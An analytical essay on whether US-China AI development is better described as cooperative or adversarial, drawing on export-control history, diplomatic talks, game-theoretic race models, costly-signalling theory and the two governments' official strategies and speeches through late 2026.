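# Cooperative and adversarial accounts of AI development between the United States and China, and the diplomatic evidence for each

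## The two ways of describing AI between the United States and China

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The two governments have been in a trade dispute over the technology since October 2022, when Washington restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers. They have also held occasional official talks about its dangers since May 2024. In 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They agreed to improve communication about AI risks and extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027, but the dispute over chips continued. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), reported from Shenzhen, describes a brief hug at the airport and new friction over chip restrictions.

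People who make or study policy on AI between the United States and China tend to describe it in one of two ways. The cooperative framing is the view that the two states share enough interests in AI to develop it, or at least manage its dangers, together. The adversarial framing is the view that AI is a contest for power in which one state's gain is the other's loss. The framing people choose affects how they interpret events. Someone who expects cooperation will see a new hotline as a first step, while someone who expects a contest will ask what the other side wants in return.

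### The case for building AI together

The boldest cooperative proposal is a joint lab, which *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) defends as a response to the danger of racing. If AI brings overwhelming military superiority, coming second could mean destruction, so a country that sees itself falling behind has a reason to attack while it still can. The paper argues that disarmament is a poor remedy because giving up advanced AI also means giving up the medicines and wealth it might produce, whereas giving up missiles frees money for things like hospitals. But since AI models are software and can be copied at almost no cost, the leading country can immediately bring the other level by sharing a copy.

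Either government could cheat by sharing a second-rate model and keeping a better one secret. To prevent this, Goldstein and Salib would merge a leading lab from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and have both governments fund the combined lab heavily enough to keep it the best in the world. The lab would train one base model and tune separate American and Chinese versions, with the computing power to run them split roughly equally between the two countries. Goldstein and Salib also argue that governments in a race will do too little to keep their AI systems under control.

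A joint lab would arguably shift the trust problem more than solve it. Each government would be secure only while the joint lab was the best, and neither could know that without knowing what the other was doing elsewhere with its own chips and researchers. Pooling most of the chips and researchers would make a secret rival project harder, but each side would have to contribute its share before it had that reassurance.

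Other advocates of cooperation ask for much less. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, bases its case on dangers that cross borders, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons. Xiao Qian worries that one government will mistake the other's malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack. Governments can want a way to clear up such mistakes even if they don't do research together.

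### The case for winning

Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, put the opposite view to a House committee in January 2026. In his testimony, FDD's *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), he argued that AI will determine whether the United States and its allies or "an axis of totalitarian ..." leads in virtually all other technologies, military and commercial. He compared selling China advanced AI chips to selling it the quiet propulsion systems of American submarines. He argued that the chips would strengthen China's nuclear forces, cyber operations and surveillance, and help Chinese companies take customers from American ones. He asked Congress to reverse the sales and, as MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China* reported, to press the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls.

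Chips are central to this argument because training an AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers using vast amounts of data, which is practical only on processors that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones. Running a finished model takes similar chips, so a country that is short of them can train fewer models, run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. Talent, data and electricity matter too, but Pottinger grants that China has plenty of those. Advanced chips are different because so few firms can make them. Nvidia's come from factories in Taiwan that depend on machines only a handful of companies, notably in the Netherlands and Japan, know how to build.

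Former National Security Council official David Feith (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, cites an estimate that the United States would produce computing power equal to 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026. The same estimate gives Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. If that is even roughly right, the export controls restrict China's access to computing power, the resource it can least quickly supply for itself.

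### How large the American lead is

Both cases depend on how far ahead the United States is and whether its lead can last. At the end of 2026, the strongest public models were American, and the best Chinese ones were some months behind. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, published in April, puts the gap at "several months or more". Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China, puts it at two to three months in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, down from an earlier 12 to 14, and points out that it shrank while Washington was tightening its controls. He concludes that the "race" has no finish line and that a lead in software is temporary, noting that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years.

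The shrinking gap supports Graylin's conclusion only if Chinese labs closed it largely without American chips. Feith cites a median estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips into China through 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. When the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi 3 model in July 2026, the White House science adviser accused the company of using advanced Nvidia servers in Thailand, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026). If Chinese labs caught up using American chips, the controls leaked, which is as good a reason to tighten them as to drop them.

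Graylin also objects to the logic of the contest. He argues that Washington treats AI as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. He prefers to model it as a stag hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, and each will go for the stag if confident that the other will too. The hunters lack that confidence, and talking can supply some of it. But Graylin concedes that the national security side of the relationship, which is what worries Pottinger, is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

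### Licences, talks and the offices in charge

An export control forbids the sale of a good or technology abroad, or requires a government licence for it. The United States controls exports of advanced chips because they are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military applications. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licences. It almost always rejects applications under a "presumption of denial" but may approve them under "case-by-case review". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), BIS moved Nvidia's H200 chip from presumed denial to case-by-case review for Chinese buyers in January 2026, on conditions that included testing in an American laboratory. Because BIS could do this without a new law from Congress, licences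 are easy to loosen or tighten during a negotiation.

A licence also does not guarantee a sale, because Beijing runs its own approval process for imported chips. The Congressional Research Service reports that an estimated 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending Chinese approval in November 2026.

Talks also differ in who takes part. Official dialogue, or Track 1, is between government representatives, who can make commitments. Track 2 talks involve only non-officials, such as scholars and retired officers, and Track 1.5 talks include some officials as well. Tsinghua and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have held 14 rounds of Track 2 talks on AI and security since October 2019. Participants can propose ideas that no government has endorsed, so agreement among them is poor evidence of what either government would accept.

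In the United States, the White House sets policy, partly through its National Security Council, and the Commerce Department handles licences. The Treasury has become central to diplomacy. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American delegation to the 2026 AI talks. In 2024, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, while China's delegation came mainly from its foreign ministry, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China's commerce ministry runs the country's export controls and takes part in the trade talks.

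The people who discuss AI risk are often not the people who decide what may cross the border, though the two groups overlap. When BIS tightened its chip rules in November 2026, it said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written them.

### Four meanings of cooperation

"AI can be pursued cooperatively" has at least four meanings, which require very different things of the two governments. The table lists them from most to least demanding. "Weights" are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

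| Claim | What governments will do if the cooperative framing is right | What they will do if the adversarial framing is right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint development | Fund shared labs, pool chips, exchange weights | Back national labs, guard weights, restrict investment and contact between researchers |
| Shared binding rules | Sign specific limits, accept checks, comply when it hurts | Refuse limits, or propose ones that mainly hamper the other side |
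| Risk reduction between rivals | Send technical experts, disclose failures, use warning channels in a real incident and during trade disputes | Talk for show or leverage, disclose little, break off when relations sour |
| Trade in chips and models | Widen licences, let buyers take delivery, leave the rules stable | Withhold the best products; treat imports as a stopgap while building substitutes |

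Evidence for one claim may not support another, and many people accept one claim while rejecting a related one. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical practice that leaves export controls out of the negotiations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) rejects any deal that would trade chips for Chinese safety commitments. Castro (2025), in *China, US can compete and cooperate on AI*, favours joint work on detecting risks and responding to incidents, and states that this does not require shared rules.

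The two governments' trade policies and safety talks have also moved separately. Washington moved to allow H200 sales four months before the two presidents agreed to start AI talks, so trade loosened with no safety dialogue in place. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that they agreed on a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. In November, BIS put new controls on overseas data centres that give remote access to American chips. That month in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), which is evidence against treating the incident channel as a step towards binding rules.

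The predictions also differ in how well they distinguish the two framings. A jointly funded lab would be very hard to reconcile with the adversarial framing, but opening a phone line fits both. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, and stayed rivals for decades. A better test is whether anyone uses the line when the news is embarrassing. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* describes sceptics' worry that Beijing will use AI talks as cover for complaints about export controls.

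Trade is even harder to interpret, because some Americans want to sell chips for adversarial reasons. They hope that Chinese companies will come to depend on Nvidia and neglect Chinese suppliers. Pottinger thinks this is fantasy, and quotes the vice chairman of China's semiconductor association, who said that the purpose of importing technology is to catch up and eventually take the lead. Such a sale is not much of a partnership, since the seller wants to keep the buyer dependent and the buyer wants to overtake the seller.

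The same person can also use both framings. When asked about shared guardrails for AI in May 2026, Trump told Fox News that they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". A moment later he said that he wanted some anyway, according to the transcript that Geopolitechs reproduces.

### Main events, October 2022 to November 2026

The Congressional Research Service supplies most of the entries on trade; those on meetings follow Geopolitechs, CBS News and Ng.

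- October 2022: The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- May 2024: Officials hold the first US-China government dialogue on AI, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Presidents Joe Biden and Xi affirm human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- January 2025: Washington issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips; it never takes full effect.
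- October 2025: China announces broad new export licensing for rare earths and other industrial inputs.
- November 2025: Each government suspends some of its newest export rules for a year.
- December 2025: Trump announces that Nvidia may sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.
- May 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to start an official AI dialogue.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet in Washington and agree on a channel for AI incidents.
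- October 2026: China adds 23 AI technologies to its list of prohibited or restricted exports.
- November 2026: BIS rescinds the Diffusion Rule and issues narrower controls; Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen.

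## How much words and actions can reveal about a rival's intentions

Whether either government should hold back on AI depends partly on what it expects the other to do. Graylin's stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma both describe this problem, and putting numbers on them shows how much trust each requires.

### The race as a game

Suppose each government must either restrain its AI development or race, without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative numbers below show what each outcome is worth to the government making the choice.

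| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint is worth 4p on average, since it earns 4 if the rival also restrains and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if 4p is greater than p + 2, or p exceeds 2/3. A government that sees a 60% chance of its rival restraining should race, even though it likes mutual restraint best.

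If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p for any probability p. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a government that plays it once should race even if it is certain that its rival will show restraint. Both governments therefore race and get 2 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 4 each.

The two framings differ on which of these games the United States and China are playing. Someone who thinks a lead in AI will be brief, or that an AI disaster would hurt the winner too, will value racing alone at less than 4. Someone who shares Pottinger's view that AI will decide who leads in nearly everything else will value it at more than 4. Evidence that the rival is sincere helps only if racing alone is worth less than 4.

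Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, sets out both games and asks what makes cooperation more likely. He thinks the strongest obstacle is the harm a country suffers if it shows restraint and its rival doesn't. If that outcome were worth 1 instead of 0, the threshold in the first game would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. A country that can survive a rival's cheating can wait and see, which suggests that restraint is easier with a long lead in AI than with a lead of a few months. Jervis also recommends inspections, and splitting a large bargain into small steps so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Such measures can make cooperation worthwhile in a prisoner's dilemma that the two sides expect to repeat indefinitely.

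Governments may also overlook the possibility of restraint. Jervis quotes a British army memo from 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covers what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, but not if neither did.

### Why peaceful governments might race

In a security dilemma, the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis's example is the British navy, which Britain needed to protect its shipping but could also use to raid any country with a coast. AI has the same problem, since a model that can find flaws in a country's own software can usually find them in a rival's.

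The rival arms itself in response, and the first state may take this as proof of hostility. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a nation planning aggression had reason to fear the NATO treaty. On that view, any Soviet objection to NATO was evidence that the Soviets were planning aggression.

In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) compares two accounts of how such rivalries lead to war. In the deterrence model, based on the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates other states' willingness to fight, and their concessions encourage it. In the spiral model, based on the First World War, two states exaggerate each other's hostility, and their threats make the conflict worse. The models imply opposite policies. For example, a chip ban that usefully weakens an aggressor would needlessly frighten a country that only wanted to be safe. Jervis points out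 that people who argue over the models mostly agree on the theory and disagree about what a particular state wants.

He thinks states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders assume their own peaceful motives are obvious, and they notice a crisis or a new weapon more than a quiet withdrawal. When American troops advanced towards the Chinese border during the Korean War, Acheson thought China would know it was in no danger. After China intervened, American leaders attributed the intervention to China's unremitting hostility.

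This is a reason to be careful about assuming the worst from a rival's behaviour, but it doesn't make the spiral model the right default. Jervis notes that tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s because their goals in China really were incompatible. He also says that Britain's belief that Hitler had limited grievances "helped destroy Europe".

### What models of AI races add

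*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of an AI race. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

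If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each weighs the extra chance of winning from a small cut in safety against the extra chance of disaster. With n teams and enmity e, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. For two teams with μ = 1 and full enmity, s is 1/2 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Halving the enmity reduces that chance to zero. In this model, the adversarial framing is partly self-fulfilling, because teams that are more hostile to a rival's success take more risks to prevent it.

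Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race can become more dangerous when teams can see each other's capability. For the same two teams, this raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67% at full enmity, and from zero to 42% at half enmity. Teams that discover they are close in capability take fewer safety precautions to get ahead.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach the opposite conclusion about secrecy. They model two firms that can change their speed of development at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so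 they cannot respond. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, and two governments that watch each other for years do look more like their firms than like the 2013 teams. That favours disclosure, although a close race could still tempt both sides to cut corners.

They also find that when the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone, and lasting joint restraint is not. When the risk is high, the leader pauses to let safety catch up, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can hold. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simpler game, where each player develops either safely or unsafely throughout. With the payoffs in that experiment, only racing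 is stable if the maximum risk of disaster is below about 52%, and only safe development is stable above about 92%. Different payoffs would change these percentages, but the range between them is wide, and within it the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to states. In its model, two states each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Both pause if both fear catastrophe enough, and both race if neither does. The model also includes a "trust" world, where each will pause if it expects the other to, and a "subversion" world, where the leader pauses and the laggard tries to overtake it. The states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, so a shrinking American lead would make a pause harder to agree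 on.

Roussel and colleagues are hopeful because they think fear of losing control of AI is growing. They cite open letters and opinion polls, which are weak evidence of what the two governments believe. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe.

Other models are more pessimistic. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Since this formula has no term for a shared disaster, a country that slows down for safety can only lose. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes disaster and still finds that states may race even when they expect racing to leave them worse off, because they expect to lose more by coming second. It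 concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a good objection in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a stag hunt a pause agreement can work by changing what each side expects the other to do.

None of these models can show which game the two countries are in, because the modellers choose the payoffs. The bleakest payoffs are open to some doubt. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, since AI is a general-purpose technology with many uses besides weapons. A country that comes second in medical AI, for example, still gets better medicine. But many scholars accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI, where second place may be worth much less.

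### What talk can reveal

Cheap talk is a statement that is easy to make whether or not it is true. Crawford and Sobel (1982) analyse it in *Strategic Information Transmission* as a message from someone who knows a fact to someone who must act on it. They show that the sender will reveal only a rough range in which the truth lies, which widens as the two sides' interests diverge.

Suppose a government has an AI accident whose severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Its rival wants to match its response to the severity, but the government wants a response 0.1 milder. The government would understate the severity if the rival believed its exact figures, so the rival can't believe them.

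Two vague messages can still convey some information. "Minor" covers everything up to 0.7 and gets a response of 0.35, the average for that range, while "serious" covers everything above 0.7 and gets a response of 0.85. At exactly 0.7, the first government wants a response of 0.6, which is equally far from 0.35 and 0.85, so it has no reason to lie when the true value is above or below 0.7. If it wanted the response to be milder by 0.25 or more, the rival could learn nothing from its messages.

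According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything when the two sides want the same thing and nothing useful when their interests are directly opposed. How much anyone should learn from friendly statements therefore depends on whether the cooperative or the adversarial account is right. Someone who thinks AI is a zero-sum contest has good reason to ignore what the other government says, so nothing it says can change their mind. But even bitter rivals usually want to avoid an accidental war, so their warnings about accidents should be more believable than their assurances about who will benefit from AI.

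### What costly acts can reveal

A costly signal is an act whose costs would deter a government that was bluffing. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands, for example by making a public promise that voters would punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by incurring them up front, as when they mobilise troops.

*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more kinds of cost. A government pays installment costs later whatever happens, as with the upkeep of a foreign base. It pays reducible costs now but can partly recover them by doing what it said it would. A government that builds bomb shelters, for instance, recovers some of their cost by using them if it goes to war. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds made a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was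 low, so a token sacrifice may persuade no more than words do.

Actions that require a sacrifice can reveal more about a government's sincerity than friendly words, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a government is sincere about restraint. A sincere government has a 90% chance of saying friendly things at a summit, and an insincere one has an 80% chance. Out of 100 such governments, 45 sincere ones and 40 insincere ones will say them, so hearing friendly words raises the observer's estimate only to 45 in 85, or about 53%. If 60% of sincere governments and 10% of insincere ones would make some sacrifice, seeing it raises the estimate to 30 in 35, or about 86%. The table adds a more sceptical observer and a third case.

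| Evidence | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Belief, starting from 50% | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly summit words | 90% | 80% | 53% | 22% |
| Costly act | 60% | 10% | 86% | 60% |
| Costly act worth faking | 60% | 50% | 55% | 23% |

If sincere governments always show restraint, the costly act moves the first observer past the 2/3 threshold in the race game but leaves the sceptic short of it, so the two can agree completely about the evidence and still recommend different policies. More summits won't help much either. The first observer would need six friendly statements to pass 2/3, and each would have to be independent evidence, not a repetition of the same talking points.

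A sincere government may also race out of fear, because it faces the same threshold. If only three in four sincere governments show restraint, an 86% chance of sincerity becomes a 64% chance of restraint, which is just below the threshold. This is the security dilemma again, since each side has to believe that the other is peaceful and trusts it in return.

The third row of the table reflects a problem that Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call the "power shift". They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. If AI might bring overwhelming power, an aggressive government would make almost any sacrifice to look harmless until it had that power. Sacrifices then reveal little, because insincere governments make them too. Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets held in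 escrow that the United States would lose if it broke its word. They add that a rival who doubts that such power is possible would need much less reassurance.

They call private assurances cheap talk but argue that officials who repeatedly stress the same goals give some evidence of what their government wants. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, also thinks private diplomacy can be informative, and discusses a case in which German leaders conveyed their position through diplomatic channels without staking their reputation at home or taking costly action.

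### Why conduct is ambiguous too

An act can be expensive and still leave its motive unclear. A ban on chip exports costs the country's own chipmakers sales, which suggests that the government cares a great deal about something. But a government that feared a rival's weapons might accept that loss, and so might one that wanted to dominate the industry. Since the ban is nearly as likely under one motive as the other, it barely changes the estimate of which motive the government has.

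In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) argues that a state's behaviour alone rarely shows whether it is driven by hope of gain or fear of loss. The Cuban missile crisis can look like two frightened countries misreading each other. Some historians think the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev also wanted the missiles to put pressure on West Berlin, which makes him look aggressive. But Jervis finds defensive motives behind Khrushchev's interest in West Berlin too, such as keeping West Germany from getting nuclear weapons. Whether he looks aggressive or defensive therefore depends on how far back one traces his motives. Historians had to turn to the archives to do this, but policymakers dealing with AI can't wait for archives to open.

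Even knowing a rival's motive might not be enough to end the competition. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which two states would both be satisfied with security but can't have it at the same time. If each feels secure only with the larger army, proof of good intentions doesn't resolve the dilemma. The same would be true if Washington and Beijing each felt safe only with the best AI. A government that says it needs the lead for defensive reasons could be telling the truth and still be impossible to reassure.

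### Whether a state is one player

All of this treats a country as one person with settled aims. But private companies build most of the leading American models, and they may race regardless of what the government wants. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models AI agreements between states, acknowledges that it does not work out how governments and their own labs would affect each other.

Patell and Guest reply that the American government buys AI from these companies for military use and may become more closely involved with them. They add that rivals may see a close connection even where there isn't one. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman level at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers linked the company's abilities to American state power. This is a good defence of the models as accounts of what governments fear, but a weaker defence of them as accounts of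 what governments can promise, because a government that cannot control its labs may sincerely promise restraint and fail to deliver it.

Governments also contain factions. One ministry may want to sell chips while another wants to ban them, so a new rule may show only which faction won the latest dispute. A modeller can partly allow for this by treating p as the chance that the faction favouring restraint will prevail. But the people in charge can change, or change their minds, and in 1978 Jervis counted this among the basic difficulties of international cooperation. Patell and Guest call it the "type shift" problem, and worry that a government's aims may grow more aggressive as overwhelming power comes within reach. They think regular diplomacy helps a little, since each meeting gives the other side newer evidence about the people it is dealing with.

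## What the two governments say: strategies, speeches and votes in international bodies

In their many publications on AI, the US government mostly describes a race and the Chinese government mostly describes a shared project, though each also uses some of the other kind of language. Nearly all of these statements are easy to make and non-binding. Comparing what a government tells different audiences is still useful, as is looking for statements that are awkward for it to make.

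### American strategies and speeches

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by stating that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Three of Trump's senior advisers signed its two-page introduction, which uses the word "race" six times. They compare the contest to the space race and argue that the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain economically and militarily. Their argument about standards implies that the United States has to beat China even in technical standards committees.

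*America's AI Action Plan* does not name China in its introduction but does elsewhere. The official summary lists "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies" among the plan's diplomatic aims, along with stricter enforcement of chip controls. It also calls for an "enduring global alliance" that keeps adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* quotes the plan's complaint about "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct from international bodies. The plan proposes using American influence inside those bodies rather than leaving them. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* says the plan presents even friendly countries mainly as potential customers or as obstacles to be brought into line.

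The plan covers some of the dangers that worry advocates of cooperation, with sections on making AI systems easier to control, testing them for national security risks and responding to incidents. But none of its headings on diplomacy mentions discussing these risks with China. The White House wanted intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign AI projects, and the Commerce Department to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. These measures suit a government that doesn't expect its rival to be candid. Ten months later, Trump nevertheless agreed to start official AI talks with Beijing, which the plan gave little reason to expect.

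At the AI Action Summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance told the other delegations that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety (Vance, 2025, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*). He said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future (The Washington Times, 2025). He promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with American chips, but he also said that America did not want to go it alone and offered to work with other countries in a "spirit of openness and collaboration".

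Vance limited his offer of collaboration. In Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to censor speech and spy on users, and some authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their militaries, and he promised to block them. His talk of collaboration is therefore not evidence for the cooperative framing, because a country can cooperate with its friends in order to beat a rival, as the Action Plan recommends.

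Trump's speech at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 is harder to interpret because reports of it differ. In *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) reported for the Associated Press that he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı used the same word in *Trump Opposes "Globalist Regulation" of AI at the APEC Summit in China* (2026). But in *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), IANS relied on notes that White House reporters share with one another and quoted him as opposing "any form of robust regulation".

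Trump probably said "globalist" regulation rather than "robust" regulation, since two agencies have "globalist" and the phrases sound similar in a noisy hall. Opposing globalist regulation means objecting to who makes the rules, which leaves room for American laws and for deals between two governments, whereas opposing robust regulation would rule out most of what anyone might negotiate. In the same speech, Trump called AI "almost completely good" but said that it had "bad elements" that needed careful management. Together, his remarks are hostile to shared binding rules but compatible with risk reduction, such as the incident channel.

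### Chinese initiatives and speeches

China's first major proposal was the Global AI Governance Initiative. Beijing released it in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme (Liu and Xu, 2025, *China's Approach to Advancing Global AI Safety Governance*). According to *Global Governance in the Age of AI*, a summary from a Chinese university, the Initiative calls for AI that is "people-centred" and used for good, opposes "technological hegemony", and calls for the United Nations (UN) to be the main forum for AI governance. "Hegemony" is Beijing's usual word for American dominance, so the text criticises the United States without naming it.

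Premier Li Qiang announced a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan appeared. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) describes a 13-point roadmap covering technical standards, infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries. PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans* adds that the Chinese plan seeks international coordination on testing for risks and responding to incidents. Just Security notes that the Chinese plan names no other country, while the American one accuses China of interfering in international rules.

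The Chinese plan is politely worded but not neutral. It calls for "non-discriminatory" governance, and American export controls discriminate against China by design. It also calls for respect for national sovereignty, which could later be an obstacle to binding limits on AI. Such limits would probably require some way for outsiders to check what happens in a country's data centres, and any government that objected could cite its sovereignty to refuse.

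Xi combined a call for AI safety with the same complaint at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI always under human control. In the next sentence he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. National security is Washington's stated reason for restricting chips. The speech therefore lends support to the suspicion that Beijing uses talk of AI safety to undermine the export controls, although a government could sincerely want both safety and an end to the controls.

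Xi said much less about safety in his November speeches. In *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he told the APEC leaders that AI was an engine of growth. He asked them to build an "open ecosystem for innovation" and encourage its broad use, and did not mention any dangers. The day before, in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026), he had asked business leaders for deeper cooperation on AI and complained that "unilateralism and protectionism are rampant". The emphasis on growth is unsurprising because APEC is an economic forum. But Trump was also in Shenzhen, and if Xi raised AI safety mainly to influence Washington, the meetings there would have been a natural place to do so.

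### What Chinese readers are told

The Chinese government talks more about competition at home than abroad. Its 2017 national AI plan set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025, Xi told the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top officials, that China should become self-reliant in AI and mobilise the whole nation's resources to do it. A country that has lost access to foreign chips would want self-reliance whatever its other aims, so the goal is not necessarily aggressive.

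Zhou (2026), in *From Technological Change to Global Governance*, an essay that a Chinese reading society circulated in September, describes the major countries as competing fiercely for the commanding heights of the future. He reports that Moonshot's Kimi 3 came fourth out of 189 models in an independent comparison, ahead of one of Anthropic's models, and that the gap between the two countries keeps narrowing. He also cites a common view in the industry that electricity has replaced chips as the main limit on computing power. That would favour China. In its own plan, the White House similarly warned that American energy capacity had stagnated while China rapidly built out its grid.

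Zhou ends his account of China's policy with the official slogans about AI for the good of humanity, though his essay is not a government document. He also presents Chinese companies' decision to publish their models' weights as both generous and competitive. Running the models costs a fraction of what American companies charge, which threatens the profits of firms that keep their weights secret.

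Scholars at Fudan University, in *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), expect that as foreign developers adopt Chinese models, the software tools and cloud services behind those models may spread too. The White House used the same reasoning for American models, saying that open ones have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. Publishing weights is therefore weak evidence of a wish to share AI. It gives foreigners something useful for free, but a government trying to win would also have good reason to encourage it.

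Official writing for Chinese readers also calls for cooperation. Three days before Xi's July speech, Huan Yu Ping (2026) argued in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, that people would benefit fairly from AI only if countries gave up the narrow thinking of "zero-sum games". Beijing tells both foreigners and its own people that China wants cooperation and that others are obstructing it, but it tells its own people more about catching up.

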